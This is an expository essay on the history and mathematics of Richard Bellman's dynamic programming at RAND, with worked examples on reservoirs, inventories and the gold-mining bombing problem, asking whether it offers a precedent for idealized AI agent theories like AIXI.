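# Was the dynamic programming of the 1950s idealized theory or applied operations research?

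## The question, and what dynamic programming is

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for making a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A store manager who reorders stock every month faces such a series, because a large order this month means fuller shelves, and less reason to order, next month. The method solves the last decision first, for every situation in which it might arise, and then works back towards the present. The American mathematician Richard Bellman (1920–1984) developed it from 1949 on at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California. It has since become a basic tool in economics, engineering and computer science.

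The US Air Force paid for most of what RAND did. Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, traces the organization back to March 1946, when the Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a contract for advice on the methods and equipment of intercontinental war. A year later, a Douglas vice president told the service that it was buying planning rather than production or research. In 1948 RAND split from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit corporation, still funded mainly by Air Force contracts. Its mathematicians nevertheless had considerable freedom. Klein describes work that began with military problems and moved on to abstract questions about the structure of their solutions.

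Bellman spent his first summer at RAND in 1948. The next summer, he recalled in his autobiography, his colleague Ed Paxson suggested that he work on multistage decision processes. Dreyfus quotes the autobiography at length in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*. Bellman chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 and said he had considered how it would sound in Washington. The first public paper on the theory appeared in 1952, and *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) surveyed the new field for the American Mathematical Society. Bellman then published a book on it, *Dynamic Programming* (1957), and *Applied Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1962) covered how to get numerical answers from the theory. Sources differ on when Bellman joined RAND full time. Klein gives 1952. *Richard Bellman at RAND*, a short notice from INFORMS, the professional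 society for operations research, gives 1953, as does Golomb's memorial tribute, *Richard E. Bellman*. Golomb also dates the invention of dynamic programming to 1953, which the 1952 paper rules out, so Klein's date is probably safer.

The dynamic programming of the 1950s can be read as an idealized theory of how a perfectly rational agent would act, with its uses coming later. It can also be read as applied mathematics for military planning, inventory and control, which Bellman intended from the start to produce numerical answers. The opening pages of his 1957 book fit either reading. The copyright page has the line "A Rand Corporation Research Study", while in the preface Bellman says he wants to introduce the mathematical theory of multistage decision processes. His 1954 survey doesn't settle the question either. Bellman writes there that the theory exists to treat mathematical problems,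 but he also lists possible applications, including production lines, patients at a clinic, the replacement of factory machinery, and stocks for department stores and military establishments. He adds that these are problems of the future as well as of the present.

The choice between the readings matters for an argument about artificial intelligence. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a model of an agent that maximizes its expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. It is incomputable, which means that no program with finite time and memory is certain to return the action AIXI would take.

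*Unbounded analysis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, uses chess to argue for studying agents that nobody can build. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper gave a procedure for perfect play, a search through every legal continuation, which would need a computer too large to exist. Shannon then turned to imperfect methods that needed less computation, and 47 years and several further ideas later, the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The article argues that anyone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power certainly cannot solve it with less, so the unlimited case is a sensible place to start. Several researchers start there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme in AI alignment, begins with AIXI, one such unbuildable agent. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls AIXI a common starting point for theories of agents and says that people are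 more or less supposed to use it through approximations.

Dynamic programming would be a good precedent for this strategy if Bellman had started from an ideal agent and the uses had followed. A theory built without regard to practice would then have paid off in practice, and it might happen again. If clients already had the problems, and people were already computing the answers, the precedent is a good deal weaker: it shows that a working planning method can grow into a general theory, and a defender of AIXI needs the reverse. (AIXI also descends from dynamic programming directly. Hutter (2016), in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, sums up his theory as Solomonoff plus Bellman, where Solomonoff stands for a way of choosing probabilities when one knows nothing beforehand. But that is ancestry. AIXI could contain Bellman's equation whatever Bellman had wanted the equation for.)

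### States, policies and the backward calculation

In a multistage decision process, someone makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The state is the information about the present situation that is enough to make the next decision. The store manager might need to know only how many items are on the shelf and how many months are left in the season, not how the items got there.

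The obvious way to solve such a problem is to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out the return from each, and pick the best. With ten options a month for a year, the list has a trillion entries. Bellman objected that the list also contains far more information than anyone needs. The manager does not have to know in January what she will order in June. She needs a rule that will tell her, in June, what to order given the stock she then has. Such a rule, which says what to do in every state, is a policy. (Bellman's survey at first defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, but within a page he has moved to the rule, and that is the meaning that matters.)

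The value function gives the best total return obtainable from each state onward. The Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the largest sum of the immediate return and the next state's value that any available decision yields. Bellman called it a functional equation because its unknown is a function rather than a number.

The equation rests on what Bellman named the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are optimal for the state it led to. If a better continuation from that state existed, switching to it would improve the whole policy, so the policy would not have been optimal. The principle requires that later returns depend only on the state, not on how it was reached. For example, if the supplier gives a discount to anyone who skipped last month's order, the stock on the shelf is no longer enough to define the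 state, and the manager has to include last month's order as well.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand. An organization has three units of some resource to divide among three activities, A, B and C, with these returns:

| Units given | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

One can pretend that A gets its share first, then B, then C, although nothing in this problem happens in time. The state is the number of units left when an activity's turn comes. The calculation starts at the end. C gets whatever remains, so the values at that point are C's column: 0, 3, 8 and 9.

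Now step back to B. With one unit left, giving it to B returns 4 and saving it for C returns 3, so B should have it. With two left, the choices are to give B nothing (0 + 8 = 8), one unit (4 + 3 = 7) or both (7 + 0 = 7). With three left, the four choices return 9, 12, 10 and 10. The results fit in a small table:

| Units left for B and C | Best decision for B | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | give 0 | 0 |
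| 1 | give 1 | 4 |
| 2 | give 0 | 8 |
| 3 | give 1 | 12 |

Only A's decision remains, with all three units available. Giving A no units returns 0 + 12 = 12, giving it one returns 6 + 8 = 14, giving it two returns 8 + 4 = 12, and giving it three returns 9 + 0 = 9. The best total is therefore 14, with one unit going to A. Two units are left, and the table shows that B should get none of them, so C gets both.

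Another method assigns the units one at a time, each to the activity with the largest immediate gain. The first unit goes to A (a gain of 6) and the second to B (4). The third adds 3 whether it goes to B or C, for a total of 13. The method misses the best answer because C's second unit adds 5, but only after a first unit that adds just 3.

At this size the backward route saves almost no work, since there are only ten possible divisions to list. With a hundred units and ten activities, there are about 4.3 trillion possible divisions, while the backward calculation takes about 41,000 additions. But if the organization has two kinds of resource to divide, with a hundred units of each, every table needs a row for each pair of remaining amounts, so it grows from 101 rows to 10,201. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

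In symbols, write *r*ᵢ(*u*) for the return from giving *u* units to activity *i*, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) for the value of having *s* units left when its turn comes. The calculation above is then

*V*ᵢ(*s*) = max over 0 ≤ *u* ≤ *s* of [ *r*ᵢ(*u*) + *V*ᵢ₊₁(*s* − *u*) ].

Bellman used a harder allocation problem in his survey. Someone divides a quantity *x* into two parts, *y* and *x* − *y*, which earn returns *g*(*y*) and *h*(*x* − *y*). Earning the returns uses up some of the resource, so that only *ay* + *b*(*x* − *y*) survives, where *a* and *b* are fractions between 0 and 1. The owner then divides what is left in the same way, and so on for ever. The value function satisfies

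*f*(*x*) = max over 0 ≤ *y* ≤ *x* of [ *g*(*y*) + *h*(*x* − *y*) + *f*(*ay* + *b*(*x* − *y*)) ].

(Bellman wrote a supremum because, with infinitely many stages, one must first show that a best choice exists.) The same *f* now appears on both sides of the equation, and there is no last stage to start from, so one has to find the whole function at once.

When the outcomes are certain, a policy is equivalent to a fixed schedule, because its decisions can all be written down in advance. When chance is involved, a policy can do better because it responds to what happens. Suppose, in the three-activity example, that after A has had its share there is an even chance that one of the remaining units spoils. Giving A one unit is still best. The policy in the table then gives both units to C if two survive, and the single unit to B if only one does, for an average total of 6 + (8 + 4)/2 = 12. No fixed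 schedule averages more than 11.5. The Bellman equation needs only a small change to handle chance, which is to replace the value of the next state with its average value. Bellman thought that listing all the possibilities was virtually hopeless once chance was involved.

### What "idealized" and "applied" can mean

People who call a theory idealized may have different complaints. One is that the theory takes the probabilities as known. Bellman's equations of 1954 do this. Wherever chance enters, he assumes that the decision-maker knows the distribution of outcomes for every decision, and Hutter accordingly presents the Bellman equations as a theory of acting in known environments. Another complaint is that the theory ignores how much computation it requires. *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to AIXI and its variants, is explicitly about what rational behaviour would be if computation were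 no issue. A third complaint is that no client has the problem, and a mathematician made it up because it was pretty or solvable.

A theory can be idealized in one of these ways but not in the others. An officer who stocks spare parts with only a rough guess at demand has a real problem, even if the mathematician helping him treats the guess as a known distribution. Shannon's account of perfect chess play leaves out the computing required, but it involves no assumed probabilities.

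"Applied" also needs a careful definition, and three tests are enough: a problem was posed if a client had it, computed if someone obtained numbers, and used if someone acted on those numbers. The example above with three activities passes only the second test, because it has a numerical answer, 14, but no client asked for it and nobody will act on it.

A method can meet one test years before it meets another. Klein gives the example of linear programming, a related method for allocating resources at a single time. The Pentagon hired the mathematician George Dantzig in June 1946 to mechanize its planning, and about ten people with hand calculators did the early computations. By Dantzig's account, the Air Force needed eight years before it could make full use of the method. So a gap between a theory and its use does not show that the theory began as an idealization. Having a client also does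 not guarantee that a method will be used. Rust (2018), in *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?*, calls the original motivation for dynamic programming "eminently practical" but finds comparatively few cases in which it has improved anyone's decisions.

The idealization that matters for the comparison with AIXI is the neglect of computing. Hutter replaced the assumption of known probabilities with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, but he kept the indifference to how much computation was needed and took it to the limit. Known probabilities in Bellman's papers are therefore not enough to make dynamic programming a precedent. One would have to show that he set up the theory without caring whether anyone could compute the answers. The 1954 survey is some evidence against that, because Bellman recommends policies rather than sequences on the ground that the sheer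 size of the older formulation "occasionally makes even a modern computing machine cringe". But he was speaking to mathematicians, and the pages of equations that follow do not include one numerical example.

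## The problems it was built for: reservoirs, spare parts and bombers

Between 1940 and 1951, a French electricity network, the US Navy and the US Air Force each had to ration something scarce over time, and people working for them arrived at much the same mathematics. Bellman came to it through the Air Force's problem with bombers. The French and Navy cases are older and show what the equations looked like before anyone had a general theory of them.

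### Water and coal in wartime France

Pierre Massé was a French engineer who built and ran hydroelectric works in the Pyrenees. After France went to war with Germany in September 1939, coal became very scarce, and the managers of the electricity network wanted to burn as little of it as they could. They could generate power with water instead, but water used one month would not be available the next. So every month they had to decide how much to send through the turbines, without knowing how much rain would fall or how much electricity people would want. Massé (1944), in *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique*, set out a method for deciding. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, reconstructs the method and the circumstances. Massé had no market price for coal, for example, so he minimized the kilowatt-hours that the network had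 to get from coal.

His rule compares the value of using a little more water now with the value of keeping it for later. The choice was hardest in late summer, because about three autumns in four were wet. Suppose that running one more unit of water through the turbines now would save a tonne of coal. If the autumn is wet, the reservoir fills anyway and a unit kept back spills over the dam, saving nothing. If the autumn is dry, the network runs short and the unit might save five tonnes. The expected saving from keeping it is a quarter of five, or 1.25 tonnes, so the manager should keep it. If it would save only three tonnes in a dry autumn, the expected saving is 0.75 tonnes and he should use it now.

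Both values shift as he releases water. Each further unit does less good now, and each unit gone makes the remaining water more precious. The manager should therefore go on releasing water until the two values are equal. Write *U*(*q*) for the coal saved by releasing *q* this month, and *W*(*Y*) for the coal that a reserve of *Y* can be expected to save later. If the reservoir starts with *X* and receives *x*, the reserve left over is *Y* = *X* + *x* − *q*. Choosing *q* to make *U*(*q*) + *W*(*X* + *x* − *q*) as large as possible gives

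*U*′(*q*) = *W*′(*Y*),

where the primes mean the value of one more unit. The equality can fail when the reservoir is completely full or empty, since the manager can't store more than the dam holds or release water he doesn't have. Massé handled those cases with graphs.

The hard part is finding *W*. The value of water saved for October depends on how it is used in October, which in turn depends on how much the manager then saves for November. Massé assumed a value for some distant month and worked backwards from it. He found the value of an extra unit of water at the start of each month by averaging over the possible inflows. For each inflow, he counted what the extra unit would be worth in the use it would be put to, either driving the turbines or staying behind the dam. The further back the calculation goes, the less the assumed final value matters. This is effectively the Bellman equation,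 written for the slope of the value function instead of the function itself.

Massé also had data for his probabilities. His colleague Robert Gibrat had shown that the logarithms of river flows roughly follow a normal distribution, and Étienne Halphen had found that each month's flow depends in a simple way on the previous month's.

Massé's problem passes the test of having a client as clearly as any problem could, because the man who wrote the mathematics also operated dams. The emergency itself was over before he had published anything. France surrendered in June 1940, a sketch of the method came out only in 1943, and the full version followed in 1944. (By 1946 Massé was stressing that his methods didn't depend on any particular social or economic system, so even an engineer with a reservoir could come to see his rule as something quite general.)

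But Massé's work is little evidence of what Bellman was trying to do. The economists who worked on inventories at RAND in 1950 had not seen it, and Klein treats the French and American developments as independent. In a 1957 address, Kenneth Arrow, one of those economists, credited Massé and the statistician Abraham Wald with first explicitly recognizing the principle of optimality, and Bellman with first seeing how general the procedure was.

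### The Navy's spare parts

The US Navy had the reverse of Massé's problem. Massé controlled the outflow from reservoirs that rain filled unpredictably, while the Navy controlled the supply to stores that ships and air bases drew on unpredictably. The economist Thomson Whitin estimated in 1953 that the Navy had to keep records on more than three million different items. Its aviation supply office alone had 250,000, about twice as many as all of General Motors. In the summer of 1950 the Office of Naval Research, which funded a good deal of American academic science at the time, brought Arrow and another economist, Jacob Marschak, to RAND to work on military inventories. The mathematician Theodore Harris helped them, and the three published "Optimal Inventory Policy" in the journal *Econometrica* in 1951.

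They started from a rule that many businesses and some military units already followed. When a storekeeper has *s* items or fewer, she orders enough to bring the stock up to *S*; otherwise she orders nothing. With *s* = 3 and *S* = 10, she does nothing when she has four items left and orders seven when she has three. The two numbers differ because each order has a fixed cost, which she would pay repeatedly if she ordered items one at a time. Klein finds the same arithmetic in General Henry Arnold's 1939 talk to aircraft manufacturers. He wanted 3,000 aircraft for operations and 2,000 more in reserve to last until the factories caught up, which in her reading makes *s* 2,000 and *S* 5,000.

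Arrow, Harris and Marschak asked which *s* and *S* were cheapest when demand was uncertain. They assumed that the storekeeper knows the probabilities of demand. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that demand in one period is no more than *x*, and let *l*(*y*) be the expected cost of the current period if it begins with *y* items on the shelf. That cost covers storage, a penalty for running out, and the fixed charge if she orders. Future costs count for slightly less than present ones, by a factor *α* for each period. Let *z* be the stock after any order, so that *z* = *S* if *y* is at most *s*, and *z* = *y* otherwise. The total expected cost *L*(*y*), now and for ever after, then satisfies

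*L*(*y*) = *l*(*y*) + *α* [ ∫₀ᶻ *L*(*z* − *x*) d*F*(*x*) + (1 − *F*(*z*)) *L*(0) ].

The integral covers the cases where demand *x* leaves *z* − *x* items for the next period. The last term covers the cases where demand exceeds the stock, so the next period starts with no stock.

For example, suppose a storeroom has space for two spare engines. In a given month there is a one-in-four chance that nobody needs an engine, an even chance that somebody needs one, and a one-in-four chance of a request for two. Storage costs 1 per engine per month, an order costs 4, any month in which somebody goes away without an engine costs 20, and *α* is 0.9. Orders arrive at once. If the storekeeper reorders whenever she has one engine or none (*s* = 1, *S* = 2), every month begins with two engines in place. A month with an order costs 4 + 2 = 6. The next month needs no order if nobody has asked for an engine,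 and this saves 4 a quarter of the time, so

*L*(0) = 6 + 0.9 [*L*(0) − 1], which gives *L*(0) = 51.

If she waits until the shelf is empty (*s* = 0), the same kind of calculation gives about 54.3. She pays for fewer orders, but some months begin with a single engine, and each of those months has a one-in-four chance of a shortage.

The equation for *L* gives the cost of following a rule already chosen and, unlike Bellman's, contains no maximum or minimum. The minimizing comes afterwards, when one varies *s* and *S* to find the cheapest pair. The 1951 paper presumed that in practice people would minimize numerically, but it did not work through an example and, as Klein notes, did not explain how to do it.

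Arrow, Harris and Marschak also did not show that the two-number rule, which storekeepers already used, was the best kind of rule. Their results left open whether a storekeeper might do better to order when six or three items were left, but not when four or five were. In 1955 Bellman and two RAND colleagues, Irving Glicksberg and Oliver Gross, settled the case in which the cost of an order is proportional to its size. With no fixed charge, the storekeeper gains nothing by waiting, so the two numbers merge and the best rule is to top up to *S* every time. In 1960, nine years after Arrow, Harris and Marschak's paper, Herbert Scarf proved that the two-number rule is optimal with a fixed charge if storage and shortage costs rise in proportion to the quantities stored or missing. His proof also covered some more general costs and allowed for delays in delivery.

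I would count this as a problem the Navy posed, though less directly than in Massé's case. The Navy had the stores, paid for the research and wanted cheaper inventories. Arrow and his colleagues decided for themselves what mathematical question that amounted to, but a client can have a problem without being able to write down its equation. The Navy does not seem to have been desperate for help, since the first head of its logistics research branch remembered having to look for people who would take the money. Klein adds that few officers could have understood the papers in *Econometrica*, and in 1955 two RAND authors, Edward Berman and Andrew Clark, wrote a simplified account for military readers.

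### Gold mines and atomic bombs

Bellman's problem reached the public in disguise. Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, describe two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, which hold quantities *x* and *y* of gold. The owner has a single mining machine. If he uses it in Anaconda, there is a probability *p*₁ that it brings up a fraction *r*₁ of the gold there and survives. Otherwise it breaks beyond repair and brings up nothing. Bonanza has its own *p*₂ and *r*₂. After each success the owner chooses again, and he wants to bring up as much gold as he can, on average, before the machine breaks. If *f*(*x*, *y*) is that best average, then

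*f*(*x*, *y*) = max { *p*₁[*r*₁*x* + *f*((1 − *r*₁)*x*, *y*)], *p*₂[*r*₂*y* + *f*(*x*, (1 − *r*₂)*y*)] }.

The gold-mining problem is a bombing problem in disguise. Klein traces it to the summer of 1951, when Edward Quade was running a RAND study that compared types of bombers and plans for repeated strikes. The machine is an aircraft with an atomic bomb, the mines are targets, and the gold is the damage that the attacker can still do to them. Bellman later confirmed that the equation came out of this work. This origin also explains why the machine brings up nothing when it breaks. Quade recalled that if the defenders shot down a bomber thirty miles short of its target, the study did not count whatever the bomb destroyed there.

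RAND's planning problem had not always involved repeated strikes. In 1950 Paxson, the colleague who had pointed Bellman towards multistage decisions, described it as choosing the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in one initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget over four years. The Air Force criticized this approach, and in 1951 RAND switched to repeated strikes. The client's complaint thus turned a single allocation into a series of decisions. (The scarcity was partly a planning convention. Quade remembered that the Atomic Energy Commission had insisted on a limit to the number of bombs, but the new bombers would take six to eight years to enter service, and by then the country could have built all the bombs it needed.)

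The solution comes from swapping two successive choices. Suppose the owner digs once in Anaconda (A) and then once in Bonanza (B). His expected return is

*p*₁*r*₁*x* + *p*₁*p*₂*r*₂*y* + *p*₁*p*₂ *f*((1 − *r*₁)*x*, (1 − *r*₂)*y*).

If he does B first and then A, it is

*p*₂*r*₂*y* + *p*₁*p*₂*r*₁*x* + *p*₁*p*₂ *f*((1 − *r*₁)*x*, (1 − *r*₂)*y*).

The last terms are identical, because both orders leave the same gold in the ground and the same chance of a working machine. So the unknown function *f* drops out of the comparison. What remains is that A should come first if

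*p*₁*r*₁*x* / (1 − *p*₁) > *p*₂*r*₂*y* / (1 − *p*₂).

The owner should compare the two mines by the expected gain from the next dig divided by the probability that the dig destroys the machine. He should choose the mine with the larger ratio, or either mine if the ratios are equal.

The swap compares only A-then-B with B-then-A, and a proof has to rule out all other sequences of digs. Bellman and Lehman start with the obvious case, in which Bonanza is nearly empty and the owner should dig in Anaconda. If B were the best choice in a state with slightly more gold in Bonanza, but where the ratio still favours A, digging there would bring him back to the region where A is known to be best, so his next move would be A. But B-then-A is worse than A-then-B in this state, so B could not have been the best choice. Repeating the argument extends the region for A to the line where the ratios are equal,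 and the same argument from the other side covers the region for B.

Suppose Anaconda holds 100 units and Bonanza 60, with *p*₁ = 0.8, *r*₁ = 0.3, *p*₂ = 0.9 and *r*₂ = 0.2. The ratio for Anaconda is then 1.2 times the gold left there, and the ratio for Bonanza is 1.8 times the gold left there. As long as the machine survives, the first four digs go like this:

| Dig | Left in A | Left in B | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Choice |
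| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 108 | A |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 84 | 108 | B |
| 3 | 70 | 48 | 84 | 86.4 | B |
| 4 | 70 | 38.4 | 84 | 69.1 | A |

An owner who looked only at the immediate expected gain would choose differently at the second dig. He would stay in Anaconda, where the expected gain is 0.8 × 21 = 16.8, rather than move to Bonanza, where it is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. But he would run a 20 percent risk of losing the machine instead of 10 percent, while there was still plenty of gold to bring up. Over the machine's whole life, the ratio rule yields about 69.5 units on average and this greedy rule about 67.2.

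In the bombing problem, bombs were supposed to be scarce, but *f*(*x*, *y*) does not track how many are left, so the machine can go on digging until it breaks. If the owner has only a limited number of digs, the simple rule can fail. Before the second dig, for example, Anaconda holds 70 units and Bonanza holds 60. If only two more digs are allowed, Bonanza followed by Anaconda yields 25.9 on average, but two digs in Anaconda yield 26.2, because preserving the machine is worth less when few digs remain. Bellman and Lehman treat a finite number of operations separately, and that version is closer to a war with a limited stock of bombs. The gold mines also have no counterpart to the empty escort aircraft in Quade's study, which looked just like the bombers and drew some of the enemy's fire.

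### Where the probabilities came from, and where the problem went

To use the rule, a planner needs values for *p* and *r*. Only two atomic bombs had ever been dropped in war, too few to supply them from experience, so RAND put a great deal of work into estimating such quantities. As Klein recounts, it had already hired Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1946 to compute the chances that various bombers would get past anti-aircraft missiles. In 1947 its staff built a physical device that simulated bombing runs. John von Neumann estimated that the calculations of bomb coverage would take at least 50 million multiplications, which helped persuade RAND to build its own computer. By 1950, before that computer was ready, Paxson's group had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations.

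Klein may be right that the numbers for Bellman's equation were readily at hand. But the 400,000 results are outcomes for configurations of bombers, not solutions of the gold-mining equation. They show that the client cared about numbers and that RAND could produce them, but they don't show whether anybody put them into Bellman's rule and planned a strike with it.

Meanwhile, mathematicians were testing how far the rule generalized. Klein writes that Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro found a counterexample with three mines in 1952. That seems to conflict with Bellman and Lehman, who extend the ratio rule to any number of mines as long as each dig takes gold from only one. They also warn that the rule fails for some other generalizations, and a later section covers a "three-choice problem". The counterexample probably involved a third choice, such as digging in both mines at once, rather than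 a third mine.

In one such case, two mines each hold 100 units of gold. A single dig has an even chance of bringing up all the gold in one mine or destroying the machine. A double dig has a 0.6 probability of bringing up 35 percent of the gold in both mines, and otherwise destroys the machine. The ratio is (0.5 × 100)/0.5 = 100 for a single dig and (0.6 × 70)/0.4 = 105 for the double dig, so the rule selects the double dig. Yet digging in one mine and then the other yields 50 + 25 = 75 units on average, whereas the double dig followed by the best continuation yields only 71.25.

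The swapping argument fails once a double dig is allowed. With two mines and no double dig, the third dig in Anaconda brings up the same amount whenever it happens, provided the machine is still working. The owner only has to choose the order of the digs, and he can find the best order by swapping neighbouring digs. A double dig changes what every later dig is worth, and the owner also has to decide whether to use it at all, which he can't work out by rearranging a given list of digs.

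Bellman and Lehman responded by making the problem continuous, so that the owner can divide the machine between the mines and change the division at any instant. With two mines, the solution is to work the one with the higher ratio until the ratios are equal, and then split the machine so that they stay equal. For this the two mines have to shrink at the same percentage rate, so the mine that yields its gold more slowly gets more of the machine's time. If Anaconda gives up its gold at a rate of 30 percent and Bonanza at 20 percent, Anaconda gets two-fifths of the time and Bonanza three-fifths. In the original problem, the owner keeps overshooting the line of equal ratios and coming back, which makes the pattern of digs much messier.

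A single bomber can't be divided between two cities, with two-fifths sent to one and three-fifths to the other. Klein says these conditions were impossible for planning a bombing campaign. Bellman and Lehman made the change for mathematical reasons. It avoided difficulties in the discrete problem and let them use the calculus of variations, the classical method for finding the best curve or function. They obtained complete solutions for two choices and for three. By then, two years after the bombing study, they were studying the equation for its own sake.

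### How far the client shaped the mathematics

In *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, Klein argues that the needs of military clients shaped this mathematics itself as well as the choice of examples. In her account, a mathematician working for himself could stop once he had proved that a problem has exactly one solution, but a client who must act needs the solution itself, preferably soon and in a form that people without mathematical training can follow. She argues that this pushed researchers towards rules of action, step-by-step calculation and approximate answers.

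Her clearest example is a project on planning production and stocks, which the Air Force and then the Navy funded at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The planning rule had to be simple enough for a middle manager to set up with a few hours' use of a desk calculator, and for an employee with no mathematical training to update in five minutes once a month. These requirements ruled out many otherwise sound mathematical methods.

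Her account also discusses the absence of prices. The French network had no market price for coal, and the Air Force couldn't buy uranium-235 on an exchange. RAND economists therefore tried dynamic programming and linear programming as ways to calculate what a little more uranium would be worth if planners used it as well as possible. Economists call this a shadow price. It is the slope of the value function, and Massé wanted the same quantity for the water behind his dams. An organization that has to allocate something it can't buy or sell has a practical reason to want the value function, even if the equation that defines it looks abstract.

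In Bellman's case, the best evidence for the thesis is the form of the gold-mining solution. The Air Force would have had little use for *f*(*x*, *y*), the average damage from a perfect campaign, but it could use a rule for picking the next target. Klein argues that this preference helped turn Bellman's attention from values to policies. When Bellman and Lehman discuss guessing a strategy and then improving it, they call the resulting steady improvement "of great importance in practical applications".

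However, in the gold-mining problem the policy is also much easier to find than *f*. The ratio rule fits on one line, while Bellman and Lehman say that *f* generally has no simple formula. A mathematician with no client might have noticed this and followed it up, and Bellman later recalled being intrigued because he had never seen a problem behave this way. The client's wishes and the mathematics were both reasons to focus on the policy, so the published solution can't show which of them Bellman was following. Other early American studies offer little basis for comparison, since the military paid for so many of them.

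The setting explains less about Bellman's first steps. In the summer of 1949 he worked with the mathematician David Blackwell on strategies for games, of which his favourite was the card game red dog. Red dog was not a military problem, but like a bombing campaign it involves a series of choices under uncertainty, with a stake that changes from one round to the next. Bellman was analysing it two years before the study of repeated strikes. Air Force problems probably led to the gold-mining equation, but they don't fully explain the interest in sequential decisions that Bellman brought to it.

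Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction, by making applied problems look like theory. The gold-mining problem had a client, but a reader who had only the published papers would think a mathematician had made it up because it was solvable. Other contrived examples in Bellman's early papers may have had clients too. Each would need its own evidence, of the kind Klein found in RAND's internal memoranda for the gold mines, because mathematicians also make up toy problems for reasons other than secrecy.

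## What the mathematical papers of 1952 to 1957 proved

*An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1953), a 107-page RAND report, treats multistage decision processes both with and without chance. David Blackwell picked out one of its problems in a review reprinted in *Richard Bellman's Books*, MacTutor's online collection of extracts. A particle is in state 0 or state 1, and the goal is to get it into state 0 in the least time. One operation reduces the probability that it is in state 1 to a fixed fraction of its previous value, and another reveals the state.

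Suppose that the fraction is 0.6, that each operation takes a minute, and that the job ends when someone sees the particle in state 0. If the particle starts in state 1, treating it *k* times and then looking takes *k* + 1 minutes and fails with probability 0.6ᵏ. The average time until success is (*k* + 1)/(1 − 0.6ᵏ), which is 5 minutes for one treatment per look, 4.7 for two and 5.1 for three, so it is best to treat twice before each look.

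The particle may have been another disguise, like the gold mines, or just a puzzle that Bellman liked. Either way, his theorems are better evidence of his aims than the particle is, because disguising a problem doesn't change the theorems.

Bellman announced the theory in 1952 in "On the Theory of Dynamic Programming", a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He described his 1954 survey, which began as an address to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953, as chiefly expository. In it he derived equations for five problems, gave few proofs and referred the reader elsewhere for the rest. "A Markovian Decision Process" and the book *Dynamic Programming* followed in 1957.

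### Why there is exactly one solution

An equation with the unknown function on both sides may have no solution, or more than one. For example, if a state returns nothing and always leads back to itself, its value must satisfy *V* = 0 + *V*, which is true of every number. If next month's returns count half as much as this month's, the equation becomes *V* = ½*V*, and its only solution is zero.

The same thing happens in general. Let *α*, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, as in the inventory problem. With known probabilities *p* and a finite number of states and decisions, the Bellman equation is

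*V*(*s*) = max over decisions *d* of [ *r*(*s*, *d*) + *α* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *d*) *V*(*s*′) ],

where *r* is the immediate return and the sum averages over the possible next states *s*′. One can put any guess for *V* into the right-hand side and get a new guess out.

If two guesses differ by at most *D* in every state, then for any given decision their averages over the next state also differ by at most *D*, so after discounting the brackets differ by at most *αD*. The maxima also differ by at most *αD*, because the decision that is best under one guess is available under the other, where its bracket is at most *αD* smaller. One substitution therefore reduces the largest gap between any two guesses to at most *α* times its previous size.

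It follows that there is only one solution. Substitution leaves a solution unchanged, so if two solutions differed by *D*, *D* would be no larger than *αD*, which is possible only if *D* is zero.

For existence, start from any guess *V*₀ and keep substituting. If the first pass changes no value by more than *c*, the second changes none by more than *αc*, the third none by more than *α*²*c*, and so on. The changes add up to a finite total, so the guesses settle down to a limit, and the limit solves the equation. After *n* passes, all the changes still to come add up to at most

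error after *n* passes ≤ *α*ⁿ*c* / (1 − *α*).

Another version of the bound uses the latest pass instead of the first. The error is at most *α*/(1 − *α*) times the largest change in that pass.

Consider a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 a month, and there is an even chance that it is worn by the next month. The owner can run a worn machine, which earns 2 and leaves it worn, or spend the month repairing it, which earns nothing and makes it good. With *α* = ½, to keep the numbers small, the equations are

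*V*(good) = 10 + ¼*V*(good) + ¼*V*(worn),

*V*(worn) = max { 2 + ½*V*(worn), ½*V*(good) }.

The solution is 16 for a good machine and 8 for a worn one. Starting from zero, three passes give:

| Pass | Good | Worn | Best decision when worn | Largest error | Error bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | run | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | repair | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 6.5 | repair | 1.5 | 2.5 |

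The owner can trust the decision well before the values are accurate. No value changed by more than 3 in the second pass, so the true values are at most 16 and 8. They are at least 13 and 5, because the guesses only rise in this example. Repairing is therefore worth at least 6.5 and running at most 6, so she can stop after the second pass.

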